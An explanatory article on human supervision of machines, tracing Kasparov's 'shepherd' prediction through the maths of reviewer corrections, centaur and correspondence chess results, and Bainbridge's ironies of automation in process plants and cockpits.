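# People as supervisors of machines: the "shepherd" prediction and what human oversight of automated work achieves

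## The prediction that people will supervise machines and make up for their faults

In human oversight of automated work, a machine performs a task while a person watches it, approves its output or steps in when something goes wrong. The arrangement is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), and power-station operators and airline pilots have worked this way for decades. More recently it has spread to radiologists who read scans alongside software, caseworkers who review computed risk scores, translators who correct machine drafts, and programmers who direct AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no direction along the way). Some forecasters expect oversight to become the ordinary form of paid work.

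Oversight is effective when having a person involved improves outcomes. A person's sign-off alone does not show this, because they may have approved the machine's output without changing anything, or changed it for the worse.

### Kasparov's shepherds

At an IBM event in New York in 2018, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, predicted a class of "expert operators, I call them the shepherds". *AI will never surpass humans, says former chess world champion Garry Kasparov* (SiliconANGLE, 2018) reported his view that these people would know exactly what a particular machine or group of algorithms requires, and that human input would "compensate for their deficiencies". He expected machines to win in any closed system, one with fixed rules and a defined objective, as they had in chess. In an open system, he argued, they would never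 work out which question to ask. He therefore predicted that each machine would specialise in its own closed system and people would specialise in managing the machines.

Kasparov had raised the idea earlier. In an interview about his book *Deep Thinking* with the science writer Bennie Mols, in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, he expected experts to become operators, like pilots flying with an autopilot. His example was online translation. A machine might be 80% accurate, and engineers might raise that to 90% or 95%, but never to 100%, and people would make the difference in the remaining few percent. He also said that chess tournaments in which players may consult engines had taught him that a weak player with a machine beats a strong player with a machine if the weak player has the better process.

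By 2020 Kasparov was describing a shepherd who intervenes less. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he said that "you just have to nudge the flock of intelligent algorithms" and they will do the rest. He compared the machine to a rifle so powerful that moving it by a millimetre shifts the point of impact a mile away by ten metres. (With a barrel a metre long, the shift would be nearer 1.6 metres.) In radiology he would rather give a strong AI system to an experienced nurse than to a top professor, because the professor would want to challenge it. As an example of what a shepherd might know, he said that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, seemed to him to overvalue bishops relative to knights. A person helping a rival engine could therefore steer the game towards positions in which that misjudgement leads to mistakes.

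These two versions are hard to reconcile. The 2018 shepherd is a specialist who knows exactly what a machine's weaknesses are, while the nurse of 2020 is valuable mainly because she interferes so little. The bishop example, if Kasparov was right about it, required the skill of a former world champion. It is therefore less clear than the image suggests who would get the job and what they would need to know.

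In 2019 the consultancy Deloitte used the word in a second sense when it sorted the ways government staff might work with machines into seven pairings, from "shepherd" to outright replacement. Its shepherd is one person who manages a group of machines and so multiplies their productivity, such as a controller who watches a fleet of autonomous buses or a nurse manager who reassigns hospital delivery robots. The important measure for this role is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Kasparov's shepherd is defined by knowledge of the machines' faults. The two can conflict, because a person watching forty buses has little time to study any of them.

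### What has to be true

The prediction assumes that machines are specialised and that each has characteristic faults, which a person can learn and correct. It also assumes that there is enough of this work to matter to people who need to earn a living.

The first has held up worst. Kasparov told Wired that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, because machines could not carry knowledge from one open-ended field to another. Large language models have since become general tools. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, as an adviser on used-car prices instead of building one. They prompted it to act as an experienced German car appraiser, and it judged asking prices from photographs and technical data. Kasparov's outlook has changed little. In summer 2026 he still described AI as an exceptional tool and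 not a superintelligence that will replace people, according to Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026).

The rest of the argument can hold without the first premise, because a general machine can also have recurring faults, but they are harder to learn. AlphaZero was close to ideal for study because it was one program playing one game, and anyone could replay its finished games. A general model may fail in one way on contracts and in another on car prices, and its maker may replace it before anyone has learned either fault. It is also unclear what kind of expert should study these faults. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a paper on how to design the overseer's interface, distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures.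 A radiologist is a domain expert, while Kasparov's shepherd seems closer to an oversight expert, since he or she has studied the machine more than the disease.

The prediction depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is odd given why organisations often buy AI systems. They hope the system will decide better than their experts do, and then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out this irony and reports mixed research findings, with operators catching machine errors in some settings but not in others.

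On the fifth, Kasparov didn't estimate how many shepherds an economy needs. He told Wired that only 4% of American jobs require human creativity and that the other 96% were "zombie jobs", dead without knowing it. He also wanted a financial cushion, perhaps a universal basic income, for the people left behind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shepherding will employ nearly everyone.

### The older vocabulary

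Engineers and psychologists had been studying these questions for more than sixty years before Kasparov spoke. In 1951 a team of ten researchers under the American psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on air navigation that contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Researchers still cite the list, though they have since proposed many other ways of dividing work. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of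 function allocation*, argue that it has lasted because it meets the criteria of a good scientific theory. Several entries now look doubtful, especially pattern recognition. The human side of the list includes the judgement and improvisation a shepherd would need, but not the ability to watch patiently over a machine that hardly ever fails.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named this kind of watching supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, but does not do the task by hand. For example, someone might start a robot vacuum and free it when it gets stuck under the sofa. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves.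 One level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, it acts on its own and ignores the person.

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are commonly used to distinguish those middle steps. With a human in the loop, the machine's output takes effect only after a person acts on it, as when a phone suggests a reply but doesn't send it until its owner taps the screen. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake. Oversight fails in the first arrangement when the person approves the output without checking it, and in the second when the person notices a problem too late.

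People who supervise machines can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An example is a driver who follows the satnav's directions into a closed road, past a sign announcing the closure. They can also show complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right, as when a shopper stops reading receipts because the till has never made a mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review that found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

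Deskilling, which is the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire one because a machine now does the task, works more slowly. A person who has driven by satnav for ten years may no longer be able to find the way across their own city, and their children may never have learned to read a map. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation deprives supervisors of the everyday practice they need when the automation fails.

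### The arithmetic of checking

Kasparov's translation example assumes that whatever errors a machine leaves behind are a gain waiting for a person to collect. Whether they are depends on two rates. Let the machine be right with probability *a*. The person puts right a share *d* of its errors, which is the correction rate. The person also changes a share *f* of its correct outputs to wrong ones, which is the false override rate. Errors make up 1 − *a* of all outputs, so corrections add (1 − *a*)*d* to accuracy. Correct outputs make up *a* of the total, so spoiled ones take away *af*. The check changes accuracy by

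(1 − *a*)*d* − *af*

and helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Take a careful reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils only 2% of correct outputs, so that *d*/*f* is 30. For every 1,000 outputs:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors | Put right | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy | *d*/*f* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 150 | 15 | +13.5 points | 3 |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 18 | +4.2 points | 9 |
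| 98% | 20 | 12 | 19.6 | −0.8 points | 49 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 3 | 19.9 | −1.7 points | 199 |

Between the second row and the third, the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same, so there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. This reviewer breaks even, fixing as many outputs as they spoil, at a machine accuracy of about 96.8%. To be useful at 99.5% while still catching 60% of errors, they would have to spoil no more than about three correct outputs in a thousand. A reviewer who approves everything has *d* and *f* both at zero, which adds the cost of a salary without changing the accuracy.

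Real people can fall far short of those rates. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 non-professionals with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to say whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each saw the AI's advice on 16 listings, chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. In 9.7% of all trials they were right to do so, and in 20.8% they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That gives a correction rate of about 39% and a false override rate of about 28%, a ratio of 1.4 where the formula requires 3. Participants averaged about 64% correct, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always following the advice.

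The participants were not shepherds in the predicted sense, because the study excluded professional dealers and sixteen cases are hardly enough to learn an adviser's weak points. Perhaps more telling is the result of improving the display to show separate assessments of photographs and specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants caught fewer of the AI's errors, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. They did better because they overrode the AI less often, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

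Telling good advice from bad is a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. The measure of sensitivity, written *d*′ (and distinct from the correction rate *d*), is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A hit is an error put right and a false alarm is a correct statement changed. Zero means the person cannot tell the two apart at all. The careful reviewer in the table scores about 2.3, and the car buyers, on their average rates, about 0.3. Anyone who counts only the errors a supervisor catches will reward suspicion, since a person who changes everything catches every error. Kasparov's preference for the nurse makes sense in these terms: he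 expected the professor's false alarms to cost more than the professor's extra hits would bring in.

The table assumes that the person checks every output, but a shepherd who knows where the machine tends to fail can improve accuracy more by checking selectively. Suppose a machine is 98% accurate overall, but 15 of its 20 errors per thousand fall within 50 cases of a recognisable kind. A reviewer who checks only those 50 corrects 9 errors and introduces fewer than one. This reviewer is no more skilled than the one in the table, but accuracy rises by about 0.8 percentage points instead of falling by 0.8. The improvement depends on the errors clustering and on somebody having found the cluster.

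The formula also treats all errors as equal. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering a needless second scan, then at 98% accuracy the 12 corrections easily outweigh the 20 or so false alarms. The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes it. If an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a share *r* of reviewed items is still wrong afterwards, review is worth the money only when the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If a review costs £2 and leaves 3% of items wrong, and an error costs £100, then items are worth reviewing when the machine has less than a 95% chance of being right. If an error costs £20, that threshold drops to 87%. Using one threshold for every kind of item would waste money reviewing some and let expensive mistakes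 through on others.

The hardest omission to repair is that *d* varies. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of trouble. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the pattern is only suggestive, but if vigilance lasts for only one task after a failure, that would be a serious problem for anyone supervising a machine that fails once in fifty tasks. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident.

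Reviewers may also lose their skill over the years. Gan and Gan model an organisation that chooses how much checking practice to pay for while an automated checker helps its staff. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps up practice and detects 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With the best checker, it lets practice lapse and detects 99.3% in normal times but only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. These figures come from a numerical illustration, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. They show how a sensible employer could, without complacency, end up with supervisors who miss most errors when the checker fails.

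### Five questions

The premises and the arithmetic lead to five questions that one can put to any job in which people supervise machines.

1. Does the person improve the result? The comparison has to be with the machine alone as well as with the person alone. Researchers speak of complementarity when the pair beats both, and it is less common than one might expect: across 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two.

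2. Can the person notice a fault? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates detecting the relevant cue from interpreting it. A reviewer may never see the evidence of an error, or may see it and take it for something harmless.

3. Can they act in time? A translator can put a doubtful sentence aside until the afternoon. A driver whose car has misread a junction may have a second or two, and needs to know what is going on before touching the wheel.

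4. Is the work sustainable and decently paid? Watching for rare faults is tiring, and it can wear away the skill it depends on. Employers may also pay less for correcting a machine's work than they paid for doing the work, which affects who will still be willing to learn it.

5. Who answers for failure? European Union law already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so there will often be a named person close to the decision when something goes wrong. Whether that person had the information, the time and the authority to prevent it is another matter, and the blame may land on them either way.

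## Chess played with engines

The shepherd idea came from chess, which is a good place to test it because every game has an undisputed result and a complete record of moves that anyone can check.

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In June 2005 the online server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants were free to use computers, databases and other people's advice. Several grandmasters, holders of the game's highest title, entered with their own computers. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, also entered, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. Both were eliminated in the main section, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). When four entrants remained, three of them grandmasters with computers, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that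 a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity in the world.

Four days later the fourth entrant, "ZackS", won. It turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, who coached soccer and ran a school's snowboarding programme, had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength based on past results) of 1685. Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated 1381. Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the rating formula, an unaided player facing a gap that large would be expected to score about one point in 300 games. Using three ordinary computers, ZackS won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a helper rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported speculation that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov himself, had been feeding them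 plans. Kasparov denied it and added that the rules would have allowed it.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov drew a general lesson from the result. He wrote that a "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer playing alone and a strong player using a machine with a worse process.

One event is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since its final turned on a single decisive game. Results in later tournaments in the series were more mixed. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2006) reported that a team from the United Arab Emirates that relied on Hydra won the second, in 2006. In the sixth, in 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished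 sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, playing together with his wife Iweta, won that final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich had written the engine Rybka and was an International Master, one title below grandmaster, so he fits the "better process" part of the claim fairly well but was not a "weak human".

### What the amateurs did

The winners described how they worked in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their account matters because Kasparov's formula would be circular if the win were the only evidence of a better process.

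They first chose their engines, relying mainly on Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 and occasionally using two others. They considered their detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular types of position one of their main strengths. They also prepared openings, one of which Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server.

During a game they drew up a short list of candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each man took different lines and had the machines analyse them in depth. When either found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. This focused the search on a few lines that the pair thought mattered, whereas an engine on its own has to search every line it rates as plausible.

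They also watched for the horizon effect. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and scores the position where it stops, so the score doesn't reflect a disaster one move later. A person who knows roughly where the search stops can push it further along a suspicious line.

In the decisive game against Dobrov, the pair, playing White, advanced a pawn on move 16, an idea Stephen had found months earlier in a correspondence game. Opening books considered the position fine for Black. On move 23 nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair moved their queen because they thought Black would then have to misplace his own queen to get his central pawns moving. A few moves later Fritz still scored the position as slightly better for Black, and the pair went on to win. One win can't prove that the engines' move was worse, but the pair were deliberately overruling a program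 they knew. They also admitted that their method broke down in very complicated positions, where an hour each plus 15 seconds a move often left them too little time to work out the answer.

### Does the operator need to be good at chess?

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, studied the same question in a much larger set of games. In 2017 they collected the records of every official tournament in which people played with engines or entered engines to play for them. They identified 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation and gathered those players' ordinary tournament games since 2000, so that they could compare the same people across three formats. In conventional chess, the person plays unaided. In "centaur" chess, the person may consult an engine at any point. In engine chess, the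 program plays by itself, and the person selects it, tunes its settings and builds its databases.

The main analysis covered 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. For each format, the researchers estimated how a player's rating affected the chance of winning or losing, controlling for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the player's age and several other factors. In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) made a player about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur chess, they found no link between rating and winning, but a higher rating still reduced the chance of losing by about 0.01 percentage points per rating point, or roughly 2 percentage points for a 183-point difference. In engine chess, they found no link between rating and either outcome.

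The engine's strength didn't predict results either. Several of the best engines were free and others cost about $60, so almost every player could use a strong one.

A player's previous record in these formats did predict results. Players whose record was one standard deviation stronger were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. Predicting results from earlier results is a little circular, so the researchers also looked at how many different engines a player had used before. Players who had used more engines tended to lose fewer centaur games. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in the field. Only six had an official chess rating, and the average was a modest 1,994.

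Krakowski and colleagues describe skill with engines as unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess. The evidence that the two are unrelated is fairly good, but the evidence for a negative relationship is thin. It comes from engine chess only, with 84 observations and a *p*-value of .063, which misses the usual standard of .05. The statistical model also follows each player over time, so it does not directly compare strong players with weak ones. Chess knowledge could still be useful when playing with an engine. Everyone in the sample played tournament chess, and the average rating was above 1,800, so the study doesn't show how someone who barely knew the rules would have done.

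### Knowing the partner

If chess skill doesn't make someone a good operator, knowledge of the machine might. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested that idea on simulated teams in *Modeling the Centaur*. Each team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1900, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The teams played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

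In the first experiment, the two members were about equally strong, with Maia alone scoring 40% and Leela alone 35%. When a version of Stockfish managed the team by picking whichever move it rated higher, the team scored 48%. Deeper search by the manager raised the team's score to 50% at most, although the manager would have scored 94% playing alone at its deepest setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which the expert manager picks the move that an expert could best follow up, but the weaker members have to play on from there.

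The next manager had no prior knowledge of chess. It saw the position but not the two proposed moves, and it learned from game results which member to trust in which kind of position. It scored 54%. This is probably the best evidence for Kasparov's preference for the experienced nurse over the professor, since knowing the members helped more than being able to outplay them. But the manager also learned a little chess. Its internal weights came to favour occupied squares over empty ones and attacked pieces over safe ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human operator should still try to learn the subject.

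The advantage faded when one member became much stronger than the other. The researchers kept Maia the same but upgraded Leela three times, strengthening the opponent to match. After the first upgrade, both managers still improved on Leela alone, and the chess expert now did better than the manager that had learned from results. After the next two upgrades, neither manager helped.

An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how both members and the opponent would continue, scored 80% with the evenly matched team and beat Leela alone even with the most lopsided one. It rarely chose the weaker member, so its gains seem to have come from a few important interventions. No real supervisor can know the opponent's future replies, and the researchers found no simple rule for recognising when to intervene. A formula that added up standard features of the position, such as material and the king's freedom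 to move, ended up choosing the same member every time. No people took part, and each trained manager was built for only one pair of members and one opponent. The results still suggest what to expect as engines become even stronger than the people who use them.

### How the margin shrank

Serious play with engines takes place in correspondence chess. Players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who had just won the federation's 32nd world championship, describes from a player's perspective how engines changed the game.

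Edwards's earlier wins show what a person could once add. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas he reached a position from a published opening guide, which gave castling as the only move. The engines of the time also favoured castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the pawn was worthless because Black could block it on the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, where the win was too far ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, with a move he had prepared before the game and that seemed to lose a piece at shallow search depth.

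In the world championship final, which began in 2020, this no longer worked. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards devised a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board and then attack on the other side. The second step alone took dozens of moves. He believed he could force the third, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player may claim a draw after fifty. He tried another route, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

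He took the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to the Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one beaten opponent had apparently made a clerical error when entering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that the whole final had only four decisive games apart from the last-placed player's 13 losses. The Spectator counted just one of the four, a win by Osipov, as an ordinary victory. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses.

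The table uses CCLA's counts up to the 32nd final and ICCF reports after that.

| Final | Years | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
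| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% |

Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins in the 33rd final to the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, during the event. The 120 games that didn't involve him all ended in draws. The ten players with those wins now share the title, ahead of the six who drew with Dronov. For the following final, the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part and started with 15. By its 2026 congress, 54% of the games in that final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!", according to Tani (2026), in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. People have not lost interest in playing, since entries for the preliminary rounds had risen by almost 23% in a year.

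### Nothing to add, or nothing that shows

These figures could mean that the person now just copies out the engine's moves. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, joked that the draws were no wonder with 17 copies of Stockfish playing. The human contributions visible in the last two completed finals were mostly failures, namely a mistyped move and abandoned games. The engines left hardly any losing errors for a person checking them to correct, but that person could still introduce some.

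The other reading is that results can't show how much the engine and the operator each contributed. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that experts already agreed that a game should end in a draw if both sides play properly. If they were right, two excellent teams will draw whether their excellence comes from the engine, the operator or both. Edwards's game with Osipov may be an example. He may well have understood something about that position that the engines did not, but he scored the same half-point as everyone else.

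Draws don't prove that the play was flawless, though. In December 2017, while the 30th final was running, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a computer world champion in 2016, and won 28 without losing any. So a leading engine had faults that a stronger opponent could exploit, yet 93% of the games in that final were draws. Correspondence players can let an engine run for days, which removes many mistakes but probably not all. A more likely explanation for the draws is that players using the same engines have the same blind spots. A fault goes unpunished when the opponent's engine has it too, and by then few operators could find it on their own.

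The finals can't show whether operators add anything, because no engine plays in them without one. A better test would pit an engine with an operator against the same engine alone, from openings that favour one side. The Top Chess Engine Championship already uses unbalanced openings to reduce draws. Without such a test, the claim that operators add nothing remains unproven. But there is no longer a case for hiring one, because employers pay for results, and at this level the results are the same.

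### How far chess generalises

Jason Collins, who is sceptical of the freestyle example, points out that it always concerned very few people. In *A New Useless Class?* (2018), he argues that most players should not interfere with their chess computer at all, and haven't been in a position to for decades. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he reports Kasparov's estimate that machines were already ahead of all but the top 5% of humans by 1977. Cramton and Stephen, who were weak players by grandmaster standards, are only a partial exception because they were unusually knowledgeable about engines.

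Chess also gave operators advantages that few jobs offer. They could test an engine privately as often as they liked and learn within hours whether a judgement had worked out. A caseworker who overrules a risk score may never find out whether the decision was right. A machine's faults are therefore much easier to learn in chess, so in this respect chess is probably too favourable a test of the shepherd prediction.

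Other features of chess worked against the human partner. The rules never change and the objective is never in dispute, so engine makers could keep removing faults until almost none affected the result. Strong engines also became cheap enough for everyone, so players no longer faced opponents with weaker ones. Krakowski and colleagues accept that machines may not replace people as completely elsewhere as they did in chess, and give perfumery as a contrast. Software has taken over part of composing scents, but it can't smell them or predict how they will make a customer feel, so some perfumers remain involved. The decline of the centaur is consistent with Kasparov's prediction about closed systems, but his best evidence for the shepherd also came from a closed system, where he expected people to lose.

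The human advantage in chess was real but short-lived. ZackS won in 2005, and in 2017 Edwards was still beating strong opponents with ideas the engines couldn't find. In the final that began in 2022, every completed game between living players was a draw.

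## Process plants and airline cockpits

A person playing chess with an engine makes a decision on every move, but an industrial plant operator or airline pilot may have nothing to correct for months and then have only minutes or seconds to act when the automation can no longer handle the situation. Aviation records are detailed enough to trace a supervisor's failure second by second.

### Bainbridge's ironies

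The best-known analysis of this work is Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial processes but includes some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that engineers who think of the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the other tasks, which may be an arbitrary mixture that nobody has thought about how to support. Designers also make mistakes, which the operator has to deal with.

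Monitoring is one of the tasks that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

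The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because recall depends on how often a person uses it. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. The control system may also have hidden a fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

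Operators have to intervene when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The first automated plants could rely on staff who had learned the work by hand, but later generations of operators would not have that experience. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

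She did not think training could solve everything. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An aircraft in flight falls between these cases, since it can't just stop. For such systems she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as set responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in the system.

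Bainbridge also described monitoring without the chance to keep up one's skills as one of the worst kinds of job, very boring but carrying a lot of responsibility. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### How people miss things

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research by Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more blips as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like device for two hours and report when the pointer made a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, accuracy generally fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

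The decline is smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of targets at the start and between just over 50% and about 75% at the end, after 80 minutes or two hours. But those experiments presented about 30 targets an hour, and people detect a smaller share of targets when they are rarer. A pilot may get only a few warnings of an approaching stall in a whole career.

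Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling a target from the background, or more reluctant to report one when unsure. They may also stop looking, or start thinking about something else.

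Pilots, unlike those radar observers, have other work to do while they watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating one.

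The routine's unchanging performance seems to have lulled people, since the constant-reliability condition included a routine that was consistently poor. So the result may not mean that supervisors stop checking a reliable machine, though people often read it that way. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. When they had other tasks, they seem to have given their attention to the ones that plainly needed it, which is not an unreasonable way to divide it. The single-task result doesn't fit well with Mackworth's, since his observers had nothing else to do and still got worse. The signals may have differed in how easy they were to see, which would matter because detection holds up better over time when signals are strong.

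*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that both complacency and automation bias affect even experts, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

### Which skills pilots keep

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their manual skills and their ability to diagnose faults. Tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator suggest that pilots keep their manual skills better than their diagnostic skills (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

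The first tests covered scanning the instruments and handling the controls. Pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand while following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and then by hand without it. Without either aid, they missed one of 48 course assignments and strayed by more than 10 knots from 15% of their assigned speeds. With the autopilot, they missed no courses and strayed from 8% of speeds, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble when abandoning a landing and climbing away by hand, missing 14 of 64 speed assignments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off, so their manual skills had held up well with very little use.

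Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and sets up each leg, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All but one could still tune a beacon, but four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot made no significant errors. The pilots could still operate the equipment but often lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

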